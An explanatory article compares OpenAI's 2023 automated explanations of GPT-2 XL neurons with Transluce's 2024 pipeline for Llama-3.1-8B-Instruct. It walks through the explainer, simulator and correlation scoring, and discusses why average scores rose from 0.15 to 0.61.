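# Why automated explanations of neurons scored low in OpenAI's GPT-2 study and higher in later pipelines

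## How OpenAI explained and scored the neurons of GPT-2

Automated interpretability is the use of one AI model to describe the inner parts of another. A language model learns to predict text by adjusting a very large set of numbers. Nobody designs its individual units, so researchers have to find out afterwards what each one responds to. Traditionally, they did this by hand, collecting the passages that activated a unit and looking for what those passages had in common. This is feasible for a few dozen units, but OpenAI pointed out when it announced its own attempt at automation that it is hard to scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

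In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, and then to score the explanations. The average score was about 0.15, where 1 is perfect. In 2024, the research organisation Transluce applied a method derived from this one to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reported an average of 0.61 on a sample of neurons.

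The two studies' average scores do not measure quite the same thing, because the studies differ in the model that writes the explanations, the model that tests them and the model whose neurons they describe. The fourfold increase in little more than a year therefore does not show that automatic explanations became four times better. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) counts OpenAI's procedure among the most successful approaches to automated interpretability, and mentions that researchers later used a similar one on Claude 3 Sonnet.

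### Tokens, neurons and activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of blocks, and produces a probability for every possible next token. GPT-2 XL has 48 blocks and about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), an attention layer in each block determines which parts of the input to focus on for the current token, and a feed-forward layer, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, then computes on the result. The neurons that OpenAI set out to explain are the units of these MLP layers. Each layer has 6,400 neurons, for a total of 307,200.

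At every token, a neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. The output is a single number, the neuron's activation at that token. A large activation means the neuron responds strongly there. A passage of 64 tokens gives 64 activations for each neuron.

Since the attention layer has already mixed in information from earlier in the text, a neuron can respond to a word in one context but not in another. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024) collects examples from OpenAI's study. One neuron responds to words for movement with the feet, such as "ran", "danced" and "tiptoed", in nearly any context. Another responds to "had" only where the sentence is about how things might have gone differently, and another to "together" only after "get". One responds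 when a sequence breaks its own pattern, as in 1, 2, 3, 5, and another activates where the next token is likely to be "from". *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, reproduces a simpler example, a neuron in the fifth layer that GPT-4 explained as responding to citations and that activates on a reference to the *Testament of Moses*.

OpenAI's method uses models in three roles. The *subject model*, here GPT-2 XL, is the one whose neurons need explaining. The *explainer* reads passages together with a neuron's activations and writes a short statement of what the neuron responds to. The *simulator* reads that explanation and a passage, without the activations, and predicts what the activations were. GPT-4 served as both explainer and simulator. The method includes a simulator because a good explanation should be enough to predict where in a text the neuron becomes active.

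### Writing the explanations

The team first needed to know what each neuron responds to most. According to Lee and colleagues, who modified OpenAI's published code for their own experiments, the team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each from GPT-2's training data through the model and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. In *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes on the paper, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) give 50,000 excerpts. The difference matters little, since both figures amount to between three and four million tokens.

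For each neuron, the pipeline then gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest single activations. Lee and colleagues, Pichat and colleagues, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) all report five excerpts, while Atkinson and Feucht report the top 20 inputs. Both numbers could be right if OpenAI kept the top 20 for each neuron and showed GPT-4 only some of them, but more sources support five as the number GPT-4 saw. Five excerpts total 320 tokens, less than 0.01% of the pool.

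OpenAI first converted each neuron's raw activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, which put every neuron's positive range on the same scale. The excerpts then went into the prompt with one token and its activation per line, separated by a tab. The conversion made the activations easy to write as text, but the prompt gave GPT-4 only their relative sizes, not their absolute ones. The prompt also included a few worked examples, with excerpts for other neurons and finished explanations, to show GPT-4 what kind of answer to give.

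Lee and colleagues found that the format takes about four times as many tokens as the plain text, and measured an average prompt of 2,338 tokens over 50 neurons, including worked examples. At that length, the explanation step alone would take roughly 700 million prompt tokens for all of GPT-2 XL, so it is understandable that OpenAI lists the amount of computing required among the drawbacks of its method. Most neurons are also inactive on most tokens, so the list is mostly zeros. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, OpenAI used a modified prompt for neurons active on fewer than 20 percent of tokens, which picks out the tokens with a non-zero activation.

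According to Pichat and colleagues, OpenAI used only the five excerpts with the strongest activations because this gave the best final scores; more excerpts did not help noticeably, and excerpts with lower activations made the scores worse. The prompt to GPT-4 therefore contained no examples of a neuron's ordinary behaviour. If a neuron's five strongest responses were to legal citations, and it responded a little less strongly to recipes and football results, the prompt would include only the legal citations. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things.

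### Simulating the neuron

In the second step, GPT-4 received the explanation and test excerpts, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token on the same scale from 0 to 10.

The obvious way would be to have GPT-4 write out a number for each token and take that number as the prediction. OpenAI's simulator gets more out of the model than that. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, describes the version that handles a whole excerpt at once. The prompt contains instructions, three worked examples and then the test excerpt, with a placeholder for "unknown" wherever an activation should stand. GPT-4 does not have to write anything. As a language model it assigns, at every position, a probability to each possible next token, and the program looks up the probabilities of the numbers 0 to 10 at each placeholder, rescales them so that they add up to one, and takes the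 average that they imply. Suppose that at some token GPT-4 gives a probability of 0.5 to "0", 0.3 to "4" and 0.2 to "8". The predicted activation is then

$$0.5 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 8 = 2.8.$$

If GPT-4 had written a single digit, it would have written 0, the most likely one, and the score would not have reflected the substantial probability it gave to some response. The procedure also takes little compute, because GPT-4 processes the whole excerpt in one pass. GPT-4 reads from left to right, so its prediction for a token can depend only on the text up to that point. This suits the task because GPT-2 reads in the same direction.

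Repeating the simulation requires access to those probabilities, which the public interface to GPT-4 did not provide in 2023. Lee and colleagues therefore used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as their simulator, so their scores are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

The explanations were tested on two mixtures of excerpts. The first was random text only, which gives a fairer picture of what a neuron does over the whole of the training data. But a neuron that is seldom active may not respond to any of a handful of random excerpts, which leaves nothing to predict. The second mixture, which the team called top-and-random, combined random excerpts with ones that activate the neuron strongly. Atkinson and Feucht give a further reason for this mixture. A polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation that holds across random text, and the team still wanted to know whether the method would work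 if somebody solved that problem. The files OpenAI released contain about ten top-and-random excerpts per neuron, with the five top-activating ones first, so each explanation is scored on about 640 tokens.

Secondary accounts disagree about whether the simulator had to predict activations for the same sequences that the explainer had read, as Pichat and colleagues write, or for unseen ones, as Lee and colleagues write. If the sequences were the same, an explanation could score well by more or less listing the words in them, and the average score of 0.15 would look even worse. Lee and colleagues are more likely to be right, because they worked with OpenAI's own code.

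### The score

The third step compares the predicted activations with the true ones. OpenAI used the Pearson correlation, a standard measure of whether two lists of numbers go up and down together. Write $a_i$ for the true activation at token $i$, $p_i$ for the predicted one, and $\bar a$ and $\bar p$ for the averages of the two lists. The score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(p_i - \bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2}}.$$

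The sums run over all tokens in all of a neuron's test excerpts, so each neuron gets one score, not one per excerpt. The numerator grows when the prediction is above its average at tokens where the activation is above its own average, and the denominator scales the result to between −1 and 1. A score of 1 means the predictions match the activations exactly once rescaled and shifted. A score of 0 means the two have no linear relation, and a negative score means the simulator tends to predict activity at the wrong tokens.

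Suppose a neuron responds to words for moving on foot, and the excerpt is the eight tokens "She ran home and then walked the dog". GPT-4 has produced two candidate explanations, a precise one, "verbs for moving on foot", and a vague one, "words about everyday life". The vague one is true of the words that activate the neuron, but also of many others. The simulator then predicts as follows.

| Token | True activation | Prediction from the precise explanation | Prediction from the vague explanation |
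|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| ran | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| home | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| and | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| then | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| walked | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| **Average** | **2.5** | **2** | **3** |

For the true activations the squared distances from the average add up to 118. For the precise explanation the squared distances of the predictions add up to 98, and the products in the top line of the formula to 106. So

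$$r_{\text{precise}} = \frac{106}{\sqrt{118 \times 98}} \approx 0.99.$$

For the vague explanation the corresponding sums are 48 and 24:

$$r_{\text{vague}} = \frac{24}{\sqrt{118 \times 48}} \approx 0.32.$$

The vague explanation still scores 0.32, mostly because the simulator correctly predicted no activation at "and", "then" and "the". Those three words contribute 22.5 of the 24 points in the top line. The other five words, which the explanation is about, add only 1.5 points, because the losses on "She", "home" and "dog" nearly cancel the gains on "ran" and "walked". A broad explanation can therefore get a modest score by distinguishing content words from function words, even if it has little to do with the particular neuron.

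The correlation also ignores the scale of the predictions. If the simulator had predicted 4.5 for "ran" and 3.5 for "walked" instead of 9 and 7, the precise explanation would still have scored 0.99, because halving every prediction halves both the numerator and the denominator. OpenAI's code has a calibration step that converts the simulator's numbers back to the neuron's real scale, and Chen points out that this does not change the score unless the conversion reverses the order of the predictions. Underestimating every activation by the same factor therefore does not lower the score, but getting the relative sizes wrong does, for instance by predicting the same middling value for a faint response and for the strongest one.

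The formula gives no score when either list is constant. If a neuron's activation is zero at every test token, for example, its activations have no spread and the denominator is zero. This is one of the problems with using random excerpts.

A high correlation with the activations does not by itself prove that the explanation captures what the neuron contributes to the model. The team therefore had a second and more demanding test, which Atkinson and Feucht call the gold standard of the paper. In this test, *ablation scoring*, the researchers run GPT-2 while they overwrite the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones, and look at how far the model's predictions of the next token shift. For comparison they overwrite the activations with the neuron's average, which amounts to removing whatever the neuron was telling the rest of the network. If $D_{\text{sim}}$ is the average shift under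 the simulated activations and $D_{\text{mean}}$ the average shift under the constant one (both measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions), then

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{sim}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}.$$

A value of 1 means GPT-2 runs just as it did with the real neuron, and 0 means the simulation was no better than the constant. Each test requires further runs of GPT-2, which would have taken too much compute for 307,200 neurons. The team found that plain correlation was a reasonable substitute and used it for nearly everything. Because GPT-4 both wrote the explanations and simulated neurons from them, high-scoring explanations might have used wording that worked for GPT-4 but meant little to people. To rule this out, the team checked that people also preferred the explanations that scored well.

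### What the scores were

OpenAI said in its announcement that the vast majority of the explanations scored badly. Pichat and colleagues give the average score as 0.15, less than half of what the vague explanation scored in the invented example. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one list that a straight-line fit from the other accounts for, which is a little over 2 percent for a neuron with exactly the average score.

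This average very probably comes from the top-and-random mixture. Chen recomputed the scores of 400 neurons from the top-and-random excerpts in OpenAI's files. All 400 matched the published scores, and their mean was 0.160. Atkinson and Feucht quote a top-and-random average of 0.147 for the neurons of layer 10. Random text alone gave lower scores, so 0.15 is the higher of OpenAI's two measurements.

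OpenAI reports over 1,000 neurons, about one in three hundred, with explanations that scored at least 0.8. It writes that such a score means "according to GPT‑4 they account for most of the neuron's top-activating behavior". The score depends on GPT-4's simulation of the neuron, and half of the test excerpts come from the neuron's strongest responses, so a high score leaves the weaker responses largely untested. A correlation of 0.8 accounts for 64 percent of the variation. Other researchers later put these high-scoring explanations through harder tests, with disappointing results. OpenAI adds that most of these well-explained neurons are not very interesting, and that it found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not understand.

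Lee and colleagues found that most of the 1,000 best-scoring neurons in OpenAI's data were in the early layers, and both Pichat and colleagues and Atkinson and Feucht describe the scores as falling with depth. This fits the usual view that early layers deal with features close to the individual word and later ones with longer stretches of text and with meaning. A neuron that responds to "together" after "get" is much easier to describe in a line, and to simulate from that line, than one whose response depends on the content of a whole paragraph. OpenAI also suspected that later layers are harder to explain, and gave this as a possible reason why its technique did worse on larger subject models.

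To find out how much of the failure was due to GPT-4, OpenAI hired contractors to write explanations too. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 "gives worse explanations than humans" and takes this as a sign that there is room for improvement. But the human explanations also scored low, according to Pichat and colleagues, which suggests that GPT-4's weakness at writing explanations was not the only problem. Either the contractors missed the pattern too, or no short sentence describes these neurons, or GPT-4 as the simulator could not make correct predictions from a correct explanation. The score does not distinguish between these causes, because a bad explanation and a bad simulation of a good explanation both lower it.

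OpenAI leaned towards the second of these. Among the study's limitations, it notes that it asked for short explanations, but a neuron's behaviour may be impossible to describe briefly, either because the neuron is highly polysemantic or because it represents a single concept that people have no word for. Atkinson and Feucht report that larger models are better simulators, but that even the best in OpenAI's experiments had not reached human performance.

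When GPT-4's explanations were wrong, they tended to be too broad, like the vague explanation above. They named a category that covered the words in the excerpts and many others, when a narrower term would have fitted better. The five top excerpts do little to prevent this because they contain many words that activate the neuron and few near misses, which are similar words that don't activate it. Without near misses, "words about everyday life" fits the excerpts about as well as "verbs for moving on foot".

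To address this weakness, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples to its own explanation, measured the neuron's activations on them, and had GPT-4 revise the explanation based on the results. For the invented neuron, GPT-4 might propose a sentence about washing the dishes. If the neuron did not activate anywhere in that sentence, GPT-4 could narrow the explanation to movement. OpenAI reports that these revisions raised the scores, as did using more capable explainer models and changing the subject model's activation function.

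In a last experiment, the team searched layer 10 for directions that were easier to explain than neurons. A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's neurons. Like a neuron, it gives one number per token, so GPT-4 can explain and simulate it in the same way. The team started from random directions and had GPT-4 explain and simulate each one. They then held the simulated activations fixed and adjusted the direction so that its real activations correlated better with them. They repeated this cycle until the score was no longer low. Atkinson and Feucht report that the directions found this way scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. That average is higher than the scores of about 98.5 percent of neurons under the original method.

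The high scores are to be expected, because the search adjusted each direction to fit its explanation. They do show that scores around 0.7 were possible on GPT-2 XL with the same kind of test excerpts and the 2023 version of GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator, as long as a short sentence could describe what was being explained.

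## How Transluce explained and scored the neurons of Llama 3.1

OpenAI reached average scores around 0.7 only for directions that it had adjusted to fit their explanations. In October 2024 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, reported scores nearly as high for ordinary neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat model with 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) keeps OpenAI's basic procedure of explaining, simulating and correlating, but changes almost every setting. Transluce wanted a searchable database of explanations, which it calls descriptions, for every neuron in the model, so that users of its Monitor interface could find the neurons behind a behaviour and adjust them.

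Transluce made many of its choices because it had so many explanations to score. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 neurons, about 1.5 times as many as GPT-2 XL. Transluce explained each neuron twice and scored 25 candidate explanations each time, for a total of nearly 23 million candidates.

### Two explanations for each neuron

The team explained each neuron twice because Llama's neurons work differently from GPT-2's. The curve that gives a GPT-2 neuron its activation hardly drops below zero, so its strong responses are all positive. A Llama neuron computes two weighted sums instead of one, passes only the first through a curve, and multiplies the results. Write $z$ for the list of numbers that enters the MLP layer at a token, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ for the two lists of weights of neuron $i$. Its activation is then

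$$\phi_i = \text{SiLU}(u_i \cdot z) \times (v_i \cdot z).$$

A neuron's activation is the product of two factors. The first is the output of SiLU, a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The second can be positive or negative. If the first factor is 3, the activation is 6 when the second is 2 and −6 when it is −2. Both are strong responses, and they may occur on quite different text.

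Choi and colleagues separately collected the excerpts that produced each neuron's most positive and most negative activations and wrote an explanation for each set, because the two sets can differ in subject. One neuron, for example, had its most negative activations on excerpts about the Pacific Northwest (Portland, Puget Sound) and its most positive on excerpts that mention the eastern Sierra and beers from the east coast.

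### Collecting the excerpts

The excerpts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots, and from a 10-billion-token portion of FineWeb, a large set of web pages. Transluce used both because the subject model was trained first on web text and then on chat, and some neurons might respond to only one of them. Each sequence had at most 95 tokens. The first 30 were the fixed opening of a Llama conversation, a header that gives the model's knowledge cutoff and a date. Transluce put this header before the web passages too, so that the model would process each one as a user message.

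Transluce divided the pool into three equal parts. The explainer read excerpts from the training part, and the team used the validation part to choose between candidate explanations and the test part for a final check. The pool was much larger than OpenAI's 60,000 excerpts. If Transluce used at least as many web passages as conversations, each part contained more than 600,000 sequences.

Within each part, the team ranked the excerpts by their highest single activation, as OpenAI had done, so the explanations are again based on a neuron's strongest responses. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviour they wanted to study sometimes depended on weaker responses, which their explanations might not cover.

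### Writing the candidates

The first explainer was GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. It read between 10 and 20 of a neuron's top excerpts, where GPT-4 had read five. Transluce also dropped OpenAI's format of one token and one activation per line, which it found hard for the explainer to take in. It left the text as running prose and put double curly brackets around the strongly activating tokens, much as Lee and colleagues had done with square brackets. The invented sentence about the dog would look like this:

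`She {{ran}} home and then {{walked}} the dog`

This format keeps the sentence intact, but it no longer shows the explainer that "ran" activated the neuron a little more than "walked", or that "home" activated it slightly. The team set the threshold for highlighting at a quantile of the activations and adjusted it so that every prompt had at least three highlighted tokens. Explanations written from this format scored higher than ones written from OpenAI's format in Transluce's own comparison.

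The prompt also contained one worked example, because one gave better results than several. The example came from the 19 "neuron puzzles", activation patterns that OpenAI had made up by hand so that the right explanation was known.

Transluce then asked for many explanations of the same neuron and kept the best, a method known as best-of-k sampling. To make the explanations differ, the team varied the worked example and the number and selection of excerpts between requests. Choi and colleagues call this method their most effective way of improving the explanations.

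Transluce uses five candidate explanations for neuron 8883 in layer 31 to show the benefit of generating several per neuron. Three of them, which suggest technical terms, official documentation or mentions of stability, score between 0.01 and 0.08. A fourth, about tokens with certain capital letters, scores 0.28. The fifth lists word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and scores 0.86. The five average about 0.25, so a pipeline that generated only one explanation would probably have published a bad one. Transluce chose this example to show the benefit, and most neurons will gain less from extra candidates.

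### What each candidate had to predict

To score a candidate explanation, the team used the 20 validation excerpts that activated the neuron most, plus five random ones. At 95 tokens per excerpt, each score used up to 2,375 tokens, almost four times as many as OpenAI used. The score is the same correlation that OpenAI used.

The random excerpts are meant to penalise broad explanations. If an explanation fits nearly any text, the simulator will predict activity in the random excerpts too, which lowers the correlation. Choi and colleagues present their mix as following OpenAI's, but random text makes up a fifth of their excerpts, compared with half of OpenAI's. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which applied OpenAI's scoring to features found by a separately trained network, used the even mix. The difference in proportions could affect the score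 even if the explanations were equally good.

### Training a small simulator

Transluce could not prompt GPT-4 to simulate neuron activations, as OpenAI had, because most commercial models don't provide the token probabilities this method needs. It found prompting a large open model too slow, because only a large model can do the task from instructions alone and OpenAI's simulation prompt is long.

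The team solved this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model whose neurons they were explaining, only to simulate. The input is an explanation followed by an excerpt, without instructions or examples. In one training item, the explanation is about due dates and deadlines for submissions or applications, and the excerpt is "Submissions are due September 1st". The model learns to predict how active the neuron was at the current token, as a whole number from 0 to 10, instead of predicting the next token.

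To learn what an explanation implies about activations, the simulator had to be trained on correct explanations, but Transluce had no easy way to get thousands of them. It could not pick out the good ones among GPT-4o-mini's candidates, because that required a simulator. Transluce therefore trained the simulator in two stages.

For the first stage, the team drew 2,000 random neurons and added 109 whose explanations mentioned one of Llama's special tokens. With two directions per neuron and 25 excerpts per direction, this gave about 105,000 excerpts. The team paired each excerpt with a random candidate explanation written for its neuron. Many of these explanations were wrong, and for neuron 8883, four picks out of five would have been of little use. But the activations were real, and across that many pairs the better explanations do correlate with activity where they predict it. Training ran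 for 1,500 steps of 64 pairs, or 96,000 pairs, slightly less than one pass through the data.

The resulting simulator was good enough to rank candidates. For the second stage, the team drew another 2,000 neurons, had the first simulator score all the candidate explanations for each, and kept only the highest-scoring one. It then trained a second simulator on these explanations, each paired with five of the neuron's 25 excerpts, for 650 steps of 32 pairs. Judged by the first simulator's scores, the second simulator learned from much better explanations than the first had. If the first simulator favored some kind of wording, the second could have learned to favor it too. Choi and colleagues mention a related risk, that a fine-tuned simulator may learn links between wording and activations that make no sense to a person.

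The two stages used the true activations of about 4,100 neurons, less than 1 percent of the neurons in the model. A random sample of 100 neurons should contain about one whose activations the simulator was trained on, so memorised activations cannot account for much of the average score.

Llama 3.1's special tokens mark the start of a text, enclose the speaker's label and end a turn. Some neurons respond strongly to them, and a correct explanation of such a neuron has to mention them. At first the simulator could not score these explanations, because it used the same tokens to structure its own input. Transluce fixed this by adding four new tokens to the simulator's vocabulary to stand in for the special tokens.

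### Training the explainer on its own best work

Transluce then used its fast simulator to improve the explainer. GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 candidate explanations for each direction of 2,000 random neurons, and Transluce used the simulator to pick the best one. It then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to write that explanation directly from the neuron's top excerpts, without a worked example. Through this distillation, the new explainer's typical explanation becomes closer to the best of the original's 50 attempts.

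The gain was modest, but according to Choi and colleagues, the original GPT-4o-mini would need about 150 candidates to match what the distilled version achieved with 50.

For the published database, the distilled GPT-4o-mini explainer wrote 25 candidate explanations for each direction of every neuron, and Transluce kept the highest-scoring one. The team then repeated the distillation by training a second explainer, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the published explanations of 8,000 neurons. This model scored slightly higher, but it ran on the team's own processors, which were in short supply, so the explanations in the database come from GPT-4o-mini, a proprietary model. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author, later summed up the pipeline as a cheap one made of open 8-billion-parameter models, which is accurate only for the models Transluce released.

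The code is public in Transluce's *observatory* (2024), and anyone can download the Llama explainer and simulator as *llama_8b_explainer* and *llama_8b_simulator*. Other researchers can therefore repeat the scoring with the original simulator, which they could not do for OpenAI's study in 2023.

Writing all the explanations cost $15,951 in GPT-4o-mini fees, and scoring them took 2,891 hours of processor time, which cost $5,174. The total is about $0.046 per neuron for all 50 candidates across both directions, excluding the training of the simulators and explainers. Writing the explanations used 50.8 billion input tokens, or roughly 2,200 per candidate. OpenAI's prompt was about as long but contained only five excerpts alongside its worked examples.

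### The scores

OpenAI's scores cluster near 0 in most layers, while Transluce's cluster near or above 0.5, with two peaks in some layers. Transluce's average score falls over the first third of the network, then rises again. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons* reports that 1.7 percent of GPT-2 XL neurons scored above 0.7 in OpenAI's study.

The scores in these distributions are slightly too high. Transluce used the same validation excerpts to choose the best of 25 candidate explanations and to score it, so some of the chosen explanations scored well partly by chance. To measure the effect, the team rescored the explanations of 100 random neurons on test excerpts that it had not used to choose them. The two sets of scores differed by only 0.04 on average. The team did not rescore the whole model, which would have taken another 116 hours of processor time. It writes that it emphasizes comparisons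 between methods rather than absolute scores.

The commonly quoted score of 0.61 comes from test excerpts. Transluce calculated it for a comparison with a human expert, averaging over 100 random neurons from all layers, each in one direction.

Four people took part in a trial round for this comparison. The one whose explanations consistently scored highest, one of the study's authors, then explained all 100 neurons. The annotator saw the same training excerpts as the explainer but not its explanations. The annotator could also score an explanation by running the simulator on the validation excerpts, then revise it. The annotator spent six hours on the task, or about 3.6 minutes per neuron, and wrote three versions of each explanation on average. Explaining both directions of every neuron in the model at that pace would take one person about 55,000 hours.

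For each neuron, Transluce used the validation excerpts to select the best human explanation and the best of the explainer's 25 candidates, then scored both on the test excerpts. The human explanations averaged 0.55 and the automated ones 0.61. The automated explanation scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons. By a paired t-test, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance is about 4 in a billion.

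Human and automated explanations can be very similar. For a neuron that responds to text about reinforcement learning, both explanations named that subject and listed typical words. The human explanation scored 0.74 and the automated one 0.83.

The comparison favoured the human in some respects, since Transluce picked its best annotator and let that person aim for a high score. But the explainer had about eight times as many attempts, and it had been trained on explanations that the simulator preferred, which gave it an advantage when that simulator did the scoring. To address this, Transluce rescored both sets with a second simulator that was only prompted. The explainer still scored higher, but both averages fell below 0.4. *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, the abstract of a conference talk by Steinhardt, calls the explanations "at or slightly above human quality". This is true of the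 automatic score, but Transluce did not ask people which explanations they found better.

In Transluce's set-up, the automated explainer averaged 0.61, and one person with about three attempts per neuron averaged 0.55. OpenAI had found the reverse, that GPT-4 explained neurons worse than human contractors, though the contractors' explanations scored low too. Since a person came close to the automated explainer in Transluce's set-up, most of the rise from OpenAI's 0.15 to Transluce's 0.61 cannot come from something only the new explainer could do. The neurons that were hard for the person were also mostly hard for the explainer.

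### What changed between the two pipelines

Both studies use the same scoring formula and the same scale from 0 to 10, and both rely on top excerpts. The table lists the settings that differ.

| Setting | OpenAI, 2023 | Transluce, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject model | GPT-2 XL, a plain text predictor with 307,200 neurons | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 458,752 neurons |
| Direction explained | Positive activations | Positive and negative activations, separately |
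| Excerpt pool | 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens from GPT-2's training data | LMSYS-Chat-1M and 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, in sequences of up to 95 tokens, divided into three parts |
| Explainer | GPT-4, prompted | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on its own best-of-50 explanations |
| Excerpts in the prompt | 5 | 10 to 20 |
| Format of the prompt | One token and its activation per line, with a few worked examples | Running text with strong tokens in brackets; one worked example at first, none after fine-tuning |
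| Candidates per explanation | One explanation published per neuron, after refining steps that Lee and colleagues mention | Best of 25 |
| Simulator | GPT-4, prompted | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned in two stages |
| Test excerpts | 5 top and 5 random, about 640 tokens | 20 top and 5 random, up to 2,375 tokens |
| Neurons behind the quoted average | All 307,200 | 100 at random, one direction each |
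| Human comparison | Contractors, who did better than GPT-4 | One author, who did worse than the explainer |

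## Competing accounts of the gap

Researchers have offered three kinds of reason for the 0.46-point gap between OpenAI's average score and Transluce's. The explanations may have improved, the test may have become easier, or Llama's neurons may be easier to describe than GPT-2's.

### Better explanations

OpenAI expected scores to rise with general progress in AI, writing in 2023 that more intelligent models would find better explanations. Its own experiments had suggested that more capable explainers produce higher-scoring explanations, although Atkinson and Feucht describe the improvement as slow.

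Lee and colleagues attributed part of the low scores to OpenAI's method. They thought some GPT-2 neurons have no simple function, but that others do and the method missed it. They suspected the prompt was at fault because the activations in it break up the text and take up space. Most of the models they used could take in only about 4,096 tokens, so this format left little room for more excerpts or worked examples.

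Transluce credits sampling, selection and distillation for the quality of its explanations. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue that even best-of-k sampling wastes information, because the explainer never receives the scores of its earlier attempts. They gave GPT-4o its past explanations with their scores and asked for a better one, in up to five rounds of eight candidates each. Scores rose in every model and layer they tested.

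Extra attempts and distillation can't easily explain the whole gap, because Transluce's human annotator scored nearly as well as the explainer with far fewer attempts and no distillation.

### A different test

Scores can also rise while the explanations stay the same. For example, Transluce's explanations scored much higher with its fine-tuned simulator than with a prompted one. Choi and colleagues had expected a difference because fine-tuning makes a model better at simulating, especially on data that resembles its training data. The mix of test excerpts also changed between the two studies.

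*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) questions simulation more generally, because it remains unclear how reliably one language model can predict another's activations, which makes the resulting scores hard to interpret. The same explanations can also fare differently on other tests. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked whether GPT-2 XL neurons activate on all the inputs that refer to the concept in GPT-4's explanation, and on no others, and found that even the most confident explanations did badly.

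In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) give the broadest warning, which is that differences between papers may reflect their pipelines and not what the papers set out to compare. They worked with features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained separately to find directions in a model's activations. They varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the phrasing of the explanation, and compared the effects with the effect of changing the type of SAE. Together, the pipeline choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did.

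This is a good reason to distrust a direct comparison of 0.15 with 0.61, but it does not show that scoring caused the gap. Van der Ben and colleagues studied SAE features, not neurons, and used the same scoring model throughout, whereas Transluce replaced OpenAI's scoring model. They also found that averages over many features were much steadier than individual feature scores, and both 0.15 and 0.61 are averages.

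### Different neurons

OpenAI raised the possibility that some GPT-2 neurons have no short description, in which case even a better explainer could not find one. There is independent evidence that neurons with several meanings are common. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an Alignment Forum essay, cites a 2020 finding by Geva and colleagues that neurons in a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

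The score can depend heavily on what is being explained. OpenAI's directions in layer 10, for example, scored high after OpenAI adjusted them to fit their explanations. Nobody adjusted Llama's neurons this way, so they could account for the gap only if they were easier to describe for some other reason.

Two differences could explain the gap. GPT-2 and Llama use different activation functions, and the activation function affected scores in OpenAI's experiments. Transluce also described each neuron's positive and negative responses separately, so each description had less to cover.

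In a footnote on their prompt experiments, Choi and colleagues report that their explainer still scored above OpenAI's average when given excerpts in OpenAI's format of tokens and activations, so the change of format cannot explain the whole gap. They list the subject model and the dataset among many possible reasons. The dataset is hard to assign to any one account because it is not a property of the neuron, yet it determines which of the neuron's responses the explainer and the simulator encounter.

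Based on size alone, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct should score lower than GPT-2 XL. It has about five times as many parameters, and Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI's scores "plummet" as the subject model gets larger. If Llama's neurons are easier to describe, differences in design or training must outweigh the effect of size.

Most of these papers give more than one account of the gap. OpenAI had doubts about both its explainer and the neurons, and Lee and colleagues blame both the neurons and the method. Choi and colleagues credit their own techniques but also point to the subject model. Liu and colleagues think that neurons with several meanings score badly because most pipelines produce only one description per neuron, so they sort a neuron's meanings into groups and write an explanation for each.

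The accounts are compatible because a simulation score depends on the explanation, the test and the neuron. How much each contributed to the gap remains in dispute.

### What a share of the gap means

A factor's share of the gap is the part of the score increase that comes from changing that factor from its old setting to its new one. The size of that share can depend on how the other factors are set. The invented scores below illustrate this for two factors, with the neurons and test excerpts held fixed.

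| | Old simulator | New simulator |
|---|---|---|
| **Old explainer** | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| **New explainer** | 0.25 | 0.60 |

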